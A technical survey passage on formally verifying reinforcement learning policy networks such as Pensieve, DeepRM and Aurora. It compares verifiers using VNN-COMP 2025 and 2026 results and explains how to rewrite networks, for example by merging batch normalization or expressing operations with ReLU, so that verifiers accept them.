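DeepRM decides which waiting job to run next on a shared computing cluster, or whether to wait. Kazak and colleagues considered a cluster with 10 units of processor capacity and 10 of memory. A small job needs one unit of each for one time step, and a large job needs everything for 20 time steps. They checked four requirements:

| Resources in use | Jobs waiting | Required decision | Result |
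|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Five small | Run one of them | Violated |
| None | One large | Run it | Holds |
| 100% | Five small | Wait | Violated |
| 100% | Five large | Wait | Violated |

The queries took a few seconds on average, largely because most of the inputs had fixed values. Each violation required only one decision.

DeepRM represents resource use as a picture, so infinitely many input values can describe the same situation, such as a processor at 50%. The extra values exist only to make the picture readable. Kazak and colleagues found that changing the values without changing the situation could trigger a bad decision. Ordinary tests might never try such meaningless changes. The researchers also cautioned that some of the systems they studied have separate checks that override the network, so a violation by the network doesn't necessarily make the whole system fail.

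The whiRL evaluation repeated the four checks on a version of DeepRM trained to decide deterministically, and again one requirement held. The paper labels it property 1, but its description matches the requirement about a single large job, the one that held in 2019.

#### Pensieve

For Pensieve, Kazak and colleagues chose situations where the right choice is clear. If the buffer is quite full, only one segment of the video remains, and recent high-definition segments arrived quickly, the agent should choose high definition. If the buffer is almost empty and recent low-definition segments arrived slowly, it should choose low definition.

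The difficult part was describing a realistic history. Pensieve's readings of network speed and download time depend on each other, because their product is the size of the segment. Four seconds of video at 4,300 kilobits per second is about 17,200 kilobits, which takes 2 seconds to download at 8,600 kilobits per second. A query that lets the two inputs vary independently also includes a download time of 0.1 seconds at that speed. That implies a segment of 860 kilobits, which is smaller than the roughly 1,200 kilobits needed even at the lowest bitrate.

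Marabou could not accept the rule that excludes such histories, because the rule multiplies two inputs, speed and time, to get a size, and the solver handles only piecewise-linear constraints. Fixing one of the inputs solves this by making the rule linear in the other.

Kazak and colleagues ran 160 queries for each property, each with a fixed history of download times and a realistic range of speeds to match. A query took about 40 seconds on average, so checking each property took about 100 minutes. Both properties were false. In 55 of the counterexamples to the first, the agent chose the lowest quality when it should have chosen the highest.

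This workaround is good enough for finding faults, since one realistic counterexample refutes a property. It would have been much weaker as a proof, because even if all 160 queries had returned UNSAT, the property would have been proven only for those 160 download histories.

In the whiRL study, Eliyahu and colleagues checked sequences of decisions covering whole short videos, using one copy of the network for each decision. For every length tested, from two to eight decisions, they found a case in which downloads were fast but Pensieve still requested the lowest quality throughout. They found no violation of the opposite requirement, that Pensieve should not keep requesting high quality when downloads are slow. They suspected the reward was responsible, because it heavily penalises interruptions to playback and so favours caution. Here too, they handled the link between speed and download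 time by fixing one of them, so the finding of no violations applies only to the values they fixed.

### Why this coverage is a bottleneck for agents

Many policy networks contain the kind of product that Marabou could not accept in a description of Pensieve's inputs. Gated recurrent units, attention and layer normalization all multiply quantities that vary with the input, and a verifier restricted to piecewise linear operations cannot represent any of them exactly. Such a verifier therefore does not cover agents with memory, transformers, or the normalized residual networks that have become popular for larger policies.

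Memory is the most serious omission, because reinforcement learning agents often cannot see everything they need at once. Eliyahu and colleagues could reasonably leave recurrent networks for later, since feedforward networks were dominant in the computer systems they studied. But Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write that recurrent networks are widely used where agents have partial information or work in groups, and that most existing verifiers are designed for feedforward networks.

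The restriction also applies to the model of the environment. To check several decisions in a row, the user must specify how the environment responds to each action, and whiRL's users had to do this with linear or piecewise linear conditions. As Zangooei and colleagues describe it, the congestion controller Aurora raises its sending rate r to r(1 + αx), where x is the network's output and α is a constant. This update falls outside the permitted conditions because it multiplies two variables, r and x. A robot's equations of motion also fall outside them because they contain sines and cosines.

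A user can replace the environment's true response with a looser, linear description that includes everything the environment might do. As with loose input conditions, UNSAT answers stay valid, but a counterexample may be impossible in practice. Such counterexamples are more common when the description is looser.

Even for a simple network and a single decision, comparing scores is not enough to verify some properties. A requirement such as "choose this action at most 1% of the time" generally depends on all the probabilities. Dethise and colleagues met this problem in Pensieve, which earlier researchers had noticed rarely chose 1,200 kilobits per second. They proved that this bitrate never has the highest probability if the last four speed measurements were all 1,200, whatever the other inputs are. Pensieve still picks it occasionally, because the deployed version they studied draws its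 choice at random. Their proof covers only the ranking of the bitrates, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

These limits also influence how people build agents. Kazak and colleagues advised designers to choose piecewise linear activations and avoid inputs that depend closely on one another. Eliyahu and colleagues called this "verification-aware design", and Zangooei and colleagues gave similar advice in 2026, as long as performance does not suffer.

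Changing a small network to suit the verifier seems to reduce its performance little. When the Verily team retrained Custard, another congestion controller, with ReLU in place of tanh so that Marabou could accept it, the new network earned similar rewards. That result is weak evidence about larger agents. Removing layer normalization from a deep policy, or memory from an agent that needs it, is a much bigger change than swapping activation functions, and neither the Verily nor the whiRL study tested such a change. The advice about inputs can also conflict with the task. Dropping download times from Pensieve's input would make its queries easier to write, but it would also remove information the agent may use.

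### How many agents fit within the limits?

These limits may matter little in practice if many control policies are small ReLU networks, and there is good evidence that many do use ReLU. The Turtlebot policies that Amir and colleagues checked consisted entirely of weighted sums and ReLUs. Zangooei and colleagues report that agents for networks and computer systems often use fully connected or convolutional layers with ReLU, and usually choose among few actions. Two of the agents they cite have six possible actions, one has 15 and one has 30.

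Small networks can also have faults worth finding. CMARS, an agent that divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users, has two or three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Zangooei and colleagues found a case where changing its inputs by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved the allocation from 3 units to 29 out of a maximum of 30.

The claim that these policies are small holds up better than the claim that they use ReLU. Custard and Aurora originally used tanh. RL-Cache, which decides what to store in a content delivery network, uses ELU, as do several recent robot policies, and tanh appears in Stable Baselines3's export examples. Published case studies make ReLU look more common than it is, because researchers have often selected agents that suited their verifier or changed the ones that didn't:

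| Study | Agents | Networks as verified | Back end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazak and colleagues, 2019 | DeepRM, Pensieve, Custard | Feedforward, piecewise linear; Custard retrained with ReLU | Marabou |
| Dethise and colleagues, 2021 | Pensieve, RL-Cache | Fully connected and convolutional with ReLU; RL-Cache's ELU approximated | CPLEX |
| Eliyahu and colleagues, 2021 | Aurora, Pensieve, DeepRM | Feedforward, piecewise linear; Aurora retrained with ReLU | Marabou |
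| Zangooei and colleagues, 2026 | Pensieve, CMARS, Aurora | Fully connected with ReLU; Aurora retrained with ReLU | Marabou, Gurobi, α,β-CROWN |

Over seven years, the number of solvers and the breadth of the questions changed more than the architectures, which barely changed. Zangooei and colleagues used two solvers to ask about wide ranges of inputs instead of the neighbourhood of a chosen point. These were Gurobi, a mixed-integer solver, and α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound.

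A verifier may not support an agent even if the agent contains only affine layers and ReLUs. Zangooei and colleagues could not use Marabou for Pensieve because the network begins by splitting its 25 inputs into groups, which Marabou did not support. Splitting is a very simple affine operation, with a matrix that contains only zeros and ones. Verily had used Marabou on Pensieve in 2019, so the obstacle in 2026 was probably how the model expressed the split.

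A solver may also fail to finish in the time available, even on a small ReLU network. Dethise and colleagues asked whether Pensieve's decision in one situation could change if all eight download times were unreliable. The solver had not finished after an hour. When they allowed only the four most recent download times to vary, it proved in about 7 seconds that the decision would stay the same.

Network size also clearly affects verification. Zangooei and colleagues compared two versions of Pensieve that earned nearly the same reward, one with 103,174 parameters and one with 27,142. The smaller version produced about 45% fewer unknown results for the property that higher speeds should not lead to lower bitrates. With CMARS, the mixed-integer solver settled every query for the networks with two hidden layers but timed out on some for those with a third layer of 32 neurons.

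The results for Aurora depend heavily on the width of the input region. The version that Zangooei and colleagues checked has nine inputs. When each input could vary over the middle 70% of its range, all three solvers proved all three properties. When the inputs could vary over their full ranges, Marabou and α,β-CROWN timed out, and the mixed-integer solver disproved all three properties. With nine inputs, the smaller region covers only about 4% of the total volume. Typical observations may well be concentrated in that region, but all the violations were outside it.

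Affine layers and ReLU are often enough for compact policies with a few meaningful inputs, and current tools can prove useful properties of these policies. This doesn't extend to agents with memory or attention, which recent research has only begun to address. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists the kinds of network that each method handles, and most are fully connected or convolutional. Two entries include recurrent networks, and the only entry for transformers is marked as not ready for reinforcement learning. The newer methods are also mostly limited to fully connected and convolutional networks. PT-LiRPA (2025), which bounds the probability of an unsafe action, covers both, and PREMAP (2025), which maps the inputs that lead to a given output, covers fully connected ones.

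The back ends now support more architectures than these case studies use. The survey lists α,β-CROWN as handling recurrent networks, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on applying it to control problems, including reachability and proofs of stability. Zangooei and colleagues say that their properties would apply unchanged to recurrent or tanh agents, and that the main requirement is solver support. Verifying a recurrent policy, though, also requires the set of memory states the agent could actually have. Marzari and Marchesini estimate that set from sampled runs, and their method returns an estimated violation rate with a margin of error instead of a proof that no violations exist.

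## Choosing a verifier by what it accepts and what it solves

Comparing a policy network's operations with the architectures that each verifier accepts rules out some tools, but it doesn't show which of the others will answer a question in time. The best public evidence on that comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. In the July 2026 edition, α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Another tool, nnenum, solved 1,378.

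### What developers say their tools accept

The table covers Marabou, which most of the agent studies used, and seven tools from the 2026 competition. The entries for those seven follow their developers' descriptions. The row for NNV also draws on *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), which describes the tool's latest version. Some of the tools need Gurobi or MATLAB, which are commercial programs.

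| Tool | Method | Architectures accepted | Complete on ReLU networks? | Hardware and licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation with branch and bound; mixed-integer programming for smaller networks | Convolutional, residual, recurrent, transformer; ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, sine and cosine | Yes | GPU; Gurobi for some queries |
| Vibecheck | Bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and branch and bound | No list, but entered in every benchmark | Yes | GPU; Gurobi |
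| PyRAT | Zonotopes with branch and bound | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, transformer; ReLU, sigmoid, softmax | Yes | CPU or GPU; closed source, free for academic research |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search combined with bounds | No list, but entered in the whole main track | Yes | GPU; Gurobi |
| NNV | Star sets | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, graph; ReLU, leaky ReLU, tanh, sigmoid | With exact star sets only | Mostly CPU; MATLAB |
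| CORA | Zonotopes, splitting both inputs and neurons | Fully connected, convolutional, some graph networks | Not claimed | GPU; MATLAB |
| nnenum | Star sets at several levels of precision | ReLU networks with any affine layers; some residual connections | Yes | CPU; Gurobi optional |
| Marabou | Constraint solving (SMT) | Feedforward, piecewise linear in the agent studies | Yes | Did not compete |

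The current version, Marabou 2.0, probably accepts more than Marabou's row shows, because its developers contributed a competition benchmark that contains sigmoids. They didn't enter the tool in the 2025 or 2026 competition, so it has no comparable results.

Some of these tools have modes with different guarantees. PyRAT's developers promise that rounding errors can't make its bounds wrong, but only when it runs on a CPU. NNV has a mode for large networks that samples inputs and estimates the reachable set statistically. That mode also reports UNSAT, but the result holds only with a stated probability.

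Tumlin and colleagues compare NNV3 with 15 other tools on ten kinds of network and problem. Of the 16 tools, 14 handle fully connected networks and 12 handle convolutional ones (one only partly). Only three handle recurrent networks, and three handle graph networks (one only partly). NNV3 is the only tool listed as supporting all ten kinds, but its developers chose which kinds to include. Transformers are not among them, and Tumlin and colleagues write that NNV3 does not yet handle attention or autoregressive networks, which feed their own outputs back in as inputs.

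### How the competition scores an answer

The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. In 2026 most teams chose a machine with 32 virtual processors and a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, and a few chose one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. Networks are stored as ONNX files, and properties are written in VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification queries. Teams vote on the benchmarks, which are sets of related queries. Benchmarks backed by at least half of the teams form the main or "regular" track, and the rest form an "extended" track.

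A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so one mistake cancels 15 correct answers. "Unknown", a crash and a timeout all score zero, and there is no bonus for speed. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which means a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080.

The organisers rerun every counterexample but can't check UNSAT answers directly, so a tool loses points for a false UNSAT answer only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, another entrant, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports UNSAT if none of them violates the property. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, but the organisers still credited it with 204 of them in 2026 and marked only two of its answers wrong. Other tools proved most of the same properties, so most of these answers were right, but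 someone who had only SobolBox would have no proof.

Rounding errors complicate even the check on counterexamples. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore published two rankings for that edition, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. These are the results for the regular track:

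| Tool | Score, exact check | Score, tolerance of 0.000001 | Queries solved, exact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 2,437 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 2,092 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 1,872 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 1,101 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 1,596 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 1,439 |

The organisers accepted more counterexamples because of the tolerance, and these contradicted proofs by other tools. CORA's count of wrong answers rose from 2 to 20 and NNV's from 0 to 19, which put NNV behind nnenum. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly inside the region. They still gave full points if the output missed a violation by at most 0.0001, but no longer counted another tool's proof as wrong because of such a near miss.

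### Results by architecture in 2026

The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400, ahead of Vibecheck (2,279), PyRAT (1,814), NeuralSAT (1,726), NNV (1,150) and CORA (1,056). nnenum came eleventh of 13 with 489.

Scores hide the differences between architectures. Grouping the benchmarks by the layers in their networks and adding up the solved queries gives a clearer picture:

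| Networks | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | NNV | CORA | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, classifying sentences | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 | 963 | 899 | 897 | 841 |
| Fully connected, other | 650 | 622 | 622 | 537 | 538 | 417 | 526 | 250 |
| Convolutional | 615 | 582 | 553 | 453 | 479 | 354 | 275 | 201 |
| Residual | 484 | 415 | 412 | 290 | 349 | 200 | 11 | 3 |
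| Mixed | 544 | 465 | 441 | 352 | 308 | 121 | 67 | 83 |
| Total | 3,373 | 3,164 | 3,108 | 2,679 | 2,637 | 1,991 | 1,776 | 1,378 |

The sentence classifiers have their own row because they make up almost a third of all queries and are small, with 128 ReLUs each. The mixed group covers networks that combine several kinds of layer or use functions such as sigmoids and sines. It includes 200 queries about vision transformers.

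α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved at least 80% of the queries in every group. The other tools fell behind as the architectures became more complicated. CORA is the clearest case. It solved 81% of the "other" fully connected queries, close to PyRAT and NeuralSAT, but only 2% of the residual ones. Its developers had entered it in the two large residual benchmarks, which contain 400 image-classification queries, and it solved none of them.

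Some totals are low partly because the teams chose not to enter every benchmark. nnenum's developers entered it in about half of the 24 benchmarks, and CORA's developers list 17. NeuralSAT's developers entered it in all 24, but it solved nothing in two.

Without the penalties for wrong answers, NeuralSAT would have finished third instead of fourth. It had 94 wrong answers and nnenum had 58, while CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each and Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV had none. The organisers also count a missing or invalid counterexample as a wrong answer, so a wrong answer isn't necessarily a false proof. Agate, a new tool, had 955 wrong answers and scored zero because of a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

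Vibecheck is also new. The Stony Brook University researchers who maintain nnenum built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. A tool's age and past competition results are therefore weak guides to its current performance.

The results overstate how well a newcomer would do with the tools, because the developers choose the settings. NNV's team, for example, picks a different sequence of methods for each benchmark. NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no tuning, which makes its results more representative. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple as a basic baseline that searches for a counterexample and computes bounds, without any splitting. It solved 1,551 queries, or 46%, so a good share of the competition's queries don't need an advanced tool.

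In another respect, the results are pessimistic because the time limits are short. The limit for a query about a sentence classifier is 20 seconds, while an engineer checking one robot policy can usually wait much longer.

### The benchmarks closest to agents

Most of the competition is about classifying images or text, but five regular benchmarks are more like the networks that control agents. A dash in the table means the developers did not enter the tool.

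| Benchmark | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | NNV | CORA | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 | 177 | 184 | 183 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| cersyve | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| NN4Sys | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 | 31 | 0 | 22 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0 | 9 | – | – |

ACAS Xu, the set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex's developers used, is now close to solved. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three of these tools solved all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query, and nnenum solved 183 without a GPU.

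NN4Sys is a benchmark of networks for computer systems, and five of its eleven networks choose video bitrates, as Pensieve does. Some of its properties resemble those that Zangooei and colleagues checked, for example that a larger input should produce a larger output. Ladner and colleagues don't break the results down by network, so α,β-CROWN, which solved everything, is the only verifier certain to have solved all the bitrate queries. The benchmark's designers simplified the original systems to suit verifiers.

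LSNC-ReLU and LinearizeNN show that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. LSNC-ReLU tests whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. Its network has six inputs and 275 parameters, and its only nonlinear operation is ReLU, so all the tools in the table should accept it. Two of them solved every query, and the others solved almost none. LinearizeNN's networks, for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft, have about 203,000 parameters, yet all seven tools solved every query. The time limits partly explain the difference, since they averaged about 15 minutes for LinearizeNN and under 30 seconds for LSNC-ReLU.

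The competition doesn't test several operations that agents use. Ladner and colleagues list the network types for 25 benchmarks, and none is a recurrent or graph network, so the developers' claims that α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV handle recurrent networks remain untested there. The list doesn't include tanh, ELU or SiLU either. The absence of tanh matters less, because tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, where σ is the sigmoid, and several benchmarks contain sigmoids.

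### NNV3 on 50 reinforcement learning queries

Tumlin and colleagues did test NNV3 on networks from reinforcement learning. They ran 50 queries with a limit of 900 seconds each and compared three of NNV3's settings with the interval bounds in MathWorks' AI Verification Library:

| Method | Proved | Refuted | Unknown | Timed out | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate star sets | 32 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 s |
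| Looser approximate star sets | 32 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 s |
| Exact star sets | 32 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 5.36 s |
| MathWorks interval bounds | 20 | 11 | 19 | 0 | 0.04 s |

Approximate star sets resolved 46 of the 50 queries in a fraction of a second each. The exact method resolved one more, but took almost 40 times as long on average and timed out twice. Intervals left 19 unresolved.

The same settings performed very differently on ACAS Xu. Of 20 queries about one property, approximate star sets proved 10, the looser version proved one, and the exact method proved eight and timed out on nine. A setting that works well for one agent may therefore fail on another, even when both networks are fully connected.

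It is hard to tell which agents the good results apply to because Tumlin and colleagues name neither the agents nor their tasks. They only label the 50 queries "RL" and list them among the fully connected benchmarks. The results support using NNV3 on some fully connected policies. They provide no evidence about policies with memory, image inputs or graph layers, although NNV3 accepts many such networks.

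### From the inventory to a tool

The inventory of operations, the form of the property and the competition results together suggest a procedure:

1. **Look for operations that combine varying quantities.** For attention, the candidates are α,β-CROWN and PyRAT. For recurrent networks they are those two and NNV, and for graph networks NNV and CORA. None of the developers' lists names layer normalization, so a policy that contains it needs a trial before anyone relies on a tool.
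2. **Check the smooth functions of one variable.** The lists for α,β-CROWN and NNV include tanh, and PyRAT's includes the sigmoid. None mentions ELU or SiLU, which many robot policies use. The lists for α,β-CROWN and PyRAT give only examples, so a missing name doesn't prove that the tool rejects the operation.
3. **If everything is affine or piecewise linear, consider the shape and size.** For a small fully connected policy with a few inputs, any tool in the table is worth trying, and nnenum needs neither a GPU nor a commercial licence. For residual or large convolutional networks, the results favour α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, followed by NeuralSAT.
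4. **Check that the tool accepts the property as well as the network.** Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could not express a property that compares two runs of a policy, so users had to merge two copies into one network. Version 2.0, released in 2026, allows several networks in one query. It also allows nonlinear arithmetic, so it should be able to express the link between speed and download time that Marabou could not accept for Pensieve.
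5. **Decide whether one decision is enough.** Checking a sequence of decisions requires the reachable set after each one, which favours CORA and NNV, since both can also analyse a controller together with the system it controls.
6. **Run a trial before the real query.** A region that contains a single observation is a good start, because running the network on that observation gives the correct answer. The region can then grow until the tool stops answering.

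Support for the new format varies a lot. Four benchmarks in the 2026 extended track, with 200 queries in total, existed only in version 2.0 of the format. α,β-CROWN solved all 200, Vibecheck 187, PyRAT 139, CORA 79 and NNV 69. NeuralSAT and nnenum were not entered in these benchmarks.

For the small PPO policy with tanh units compared earlier, the procedure makes α,β-CROWN and NNV the natural choices. For the SimBa policy it was compared with, which uses layer normalization, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT are candidates for a trial, but no published result shows whether either will work. For Pensieve, α,β-CROWN has the best record on similar networks.

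Running a second tool on the properties that the first fails to settle can also help. In a 2026 benchmark of difficult image classifiers, Vibecheck took about four seconds to find a counterexample to a property that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle. Agreement between two tools also makes an UNSAT answer more credible, especially if they use different methods. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN would be a poor pair for this purpose because both rely on the same library for their bounds.

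### How the choice goes wrong

An unsupported operation is the easiest failure to recognise, since the tool usually stops with an error while reading the file. The operation can be trivial, like the input splitting that kept Zangooei and colleagues from using Marabou on Pensieve. Agate could not read networks in which the size of an intermediate result depends on the input. Another tool may accept the same file, and exporting the network differently is often enough to fix the problem.

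A verifier can run out of memory on agents that take images as input. If every pixel of the Atari network's input may vary, a star set needs one generator per pixel. After the first convolution, the generators hold as many numbers as the full convolution matrix, which takes 1.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Relaxing the ReLUs that follow can add up to 12,800 more generators. One such set fits on a 24-gigabyte GPU, but branch and bound often processes many cases at once. The user can process fewer cases at a time, let fewer pixels vary or switch to a CPU with more memory.

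"Unknown" means the tool finished but its bounds were too loose to settle the query. More time won't help if the method never splits the problem. SuperSimple settled only 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries, while three tools that use branch and bound settled all of them. The remedy is a tighter relaxation or a complete method, though a complete method may time out instead, as NNV3's exact star sets did.

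A timeout is the hardest failure to interpret, because the verifier might have needed one more second or another year. Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries about six image classifiers, and it timed out on 5% of them. For one pair of classifiers with the same training data and input region, it timed out on 14.3% of queries about the wider network and 6.6% of queries about the narrower one. For another pair, width made no difference. After a timeout, a user can allow more time, divide the input region among several machines, query a smaller region or change the network.

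## Rewriting or retraining a network so that a verifier accepts it

A verifier that rejects a policy network may still accept a changed version of it. Some changes keep the output the same for every input in question, so a proof about either network holds for both. Other changes produce a network that only behaves much like the original, and a proof about the new network doesn't cover the old one.

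Before rewriting or retraining a network, it is worth checking whether any current tool accepts it unchanged. Verifiers that conform to version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format have a command that lists what they support, and the VNN-LIB project collects these lists in its searchable *VNN-LIB Solver Database*.

### Merging affine steps

Some verifiers reject batch normalization, but it is easy to remove. During training, it rescales each neuron's value z using the mean and variance of the current batch. After training, the mean μ and variance σ² stay fixed, and the operation computes γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β, where γ and β are learned constants and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This formula is affine, so it can be merged into an affine layer just before it.

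Suppose the layer computes z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1, and the normalization has μ = 3, σ² = 4, γ = 6 and β = 1. Ignoring ε, the result is

6(z − 3)/2 + 1 = 3z − 8 = 6x₁ − 3x₂ − 5.

A single layer with weights 6 and −3 and bias −5 therefore replaces both steps. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, for example, the original gives z = 2 and then −2, and the merged layer also gives −2. Layer normalization can't be merged like this, because it recomputes its mean and variance for each input.

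*DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) automated this and six other simplifications. The tool reads an ONNX file, simplifies the graph and translates it into the format of any of 13 verifiers. It also deletes operations that do nothing, merges consecutive affine layers and attaches separate padding steps to the convolutions that follow them.

DNNV merges two convolutions only if neither pads its input, because merging them otherwise can change the network's outputs. For example, if a network normalizes an image and then pads it with zeros, merging the normalization into the next convolution would put the zeros before the normalization and change the outputs near the edges.

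Parallel paths can also be merged into a single chain of layers. Two-level lattice networks, which combine affine functions through minimums and maximums, have several paths, but many tools accept only fully connected layers. Kaulen and colleagues describe how the designer of a competition benchmark made of these networks therefore stacked the paths. If one path multiplies its input by a matrix A and another by B, one larger matrix with A and B on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere performs both multiplications. Stacking makes the networks larger. The largest in the benchmark has 67 million parameters, many of them zero, although it has only two inputs and one output.

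The same method should remove the input splitting that kept Zangooei and colleagues from using Marabou on Pensieve. A single matrix with 25 columns can replace the splitting and the six affine layers after it if each row holds the weights for its own group of inputs and zeros for all other inputs.

### Writing other operations with ReLU

Max pooling outputs the largest number in a small window. For two numbers, max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y. In a network that strictly alternates affine and ReLU layers, the separate y also has to pass through the ReLU layer unchanged. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* solves this with a lower bound l on y:

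max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − l) + l.

Since y − l is never negative, the second ReLU never changes anything.

A 2-by-2 window needs three such comparisons: one within each of two pairs of numbers, and one between the larger numbers from each pair. *CAPM* (2024) instead compares each number in turn with the largest so far. Both methods add three ReLUs per window that can switch between active and inactive, so a pooling layer with 10,000 outputs adds 30,000. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the Planet verifier, handles max pooling directly to avoid this growth.

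The rewrite can also loosen the bounds. Bollig's small network uses ReLUs to compute the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1, and interval analysis gives it an upper bound of 2. A tool that handles the maximum directly gets the exact bound of 1 in one step. If a verifier supports max pooling, it is usually better not to rewrite the operation.

Several other operations in robot policies have exact rewrites:

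- **Clipping** to between −5 and 5, which the *LACE-CRAFT* walking policy applies to its inputs, equals −5 + ReLU(z + 5) − ReLU(z − 5).
- **Tanh** is a rescaled sigmoid, so a tool that supports only the sigmoid can still handle it.
- **ELU** equals ReLU(z) + exp(−ReLU(−z)) − 1, which helps if the tool supports the exponential function.

Residual connections need more care, because the block's input x bypasses its ReLUs. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) showed in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* how to remove the bypass by passing x through a ReLU, adding a constant beforehand and subtracting it afterwards. For example, if x lies between −3 and 3, ReLU(x + 3) − 3 equals x. Their tool, REDNet, uses this method to turn branching ReLU networks into plain chains of layers.

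The rewritten network matches the original only on the input region for which REDNet computed the constants. If x were −4, the expression above would give −3. Someone who reuses the file for a wider region may therefore get a proof about the wrong function.

REDNet also uses the region to shrink the network. It deletes ReLUs that are always inactive there and merges those that are always active into fewer ReLUs. Across 12 image classifiers, the reduced networks had on average about a tenth as many ReLUs as the originals.

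### Building the property into the network

Rewriting a network can help when a verifier accepts the network but not the property. In LinearizeNN, a benchmark about a taxiing aircraft, the property is that a controller's output stays close to an affine function of its input. VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express this relation between inputs and outputs, so the benchmark's networks have an added skip connection that carries the inputs to the end of the network, where an added affine layer computes the difference. In one dimension, the requirement that y be within 0.1 of 2x becomes a limit on a new output, d = y − 2x, which must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The same method could show that a learned policy always stays close to a simple controller that engineers already trust.

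DNNV adds layers to a network to work with verifiers that accept only one kind of property. For each inequality a·y ≤ b in the output condition Q, it adds a unit that computes ReLU(a·y − b), then sums these units. The sum is zero exactly when all the inequalities hold. For the query about whether Pensieve picks bitrate i, the sum would be Σⱼ ReLU(yⱼ − yᵢ), and proving that it is always positive proves that Pensieve never picks that bitrate.

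The ml4acopf benchmark builds much more into the network. Its original network predicts settings for an electricity grid using only affine operations and ReLUs. The physical limits on those settings involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB cannot express, so the designers added layers that calculate how far each prediction breaks the limits. This moves the difficulty from the property to the network, because the verifier now has to bound sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids as well as ReLUs.

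These additions leave the original outputs unchanged, so a proof still applies to the original network. But *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that the verified file is no longer the deployed one. It also notes that merging two copies of a network prevents a solver from sharing bounds between them. Version 2.0 lets a query refer to several networks and declare that two of them are identical. Its conditions can also combine inputs with outputs, so LinearizeNN's skip connection should be unnecessary in tools that fully support the new version. The format still has no sine or cosine, so ml4acopf would need its extra layers.

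For properties that involve several networks, *CAISAR release 2.0* describes a tool that automatically merges the networks and parts of the specification into one ONNX file.

LinearizeNN also changes the network's inputs. The original controller takes camera images, but the benchmark puts an image generator in front of it, so the inputs become the aircraft's position and heading plus two numbers that represent the surroundings. The query then has four inputs instead of one per pixel, but a proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

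### How much rewriting helps

Shriver and colleagues tested DNNV with 13 verifiers and 19 benchmarks. They excluded 24 of the 247 verifier-benchmark pairs because the verifier could not handle the activation functions. Of the other 223 pairs, the verifiers could run 68 (30%) without DNNV and 166 (74%) with it. DNNV increased the number of benchmarks a verifier could run from about 5 to about 13 on average, from 5 to 16 for Planet, and from 1 to 13 for nnenum.

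These figures count only acceptance, and simplification accounts for just part of the gain. In 2021, most verifiers had their own file formats, and some had properties written into their source code, so translation probably accounts for much of the improvement. ONNX and VNN-LIB have since removed much of the need for translation.

Zhong and colleagues also measured what the verifiers could prove. PRIMA, an incomplete verifier, crashed on a residual network with 71,650 ReLUs. It accepted the reduced version but proved only one of 31 properties. VeriNet, another verifier, proved 18 of 60 properties on the reduced versions of two convolutional networks that it had not supported. α,β-CROWN already accepted all 12 original networks, but with the reduced versions it proved 346 properties instead of 335 and ran about 1.5 times as fast on average. A verifier may therefore accept a rewritten network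 and still leave most of the properties undecided.

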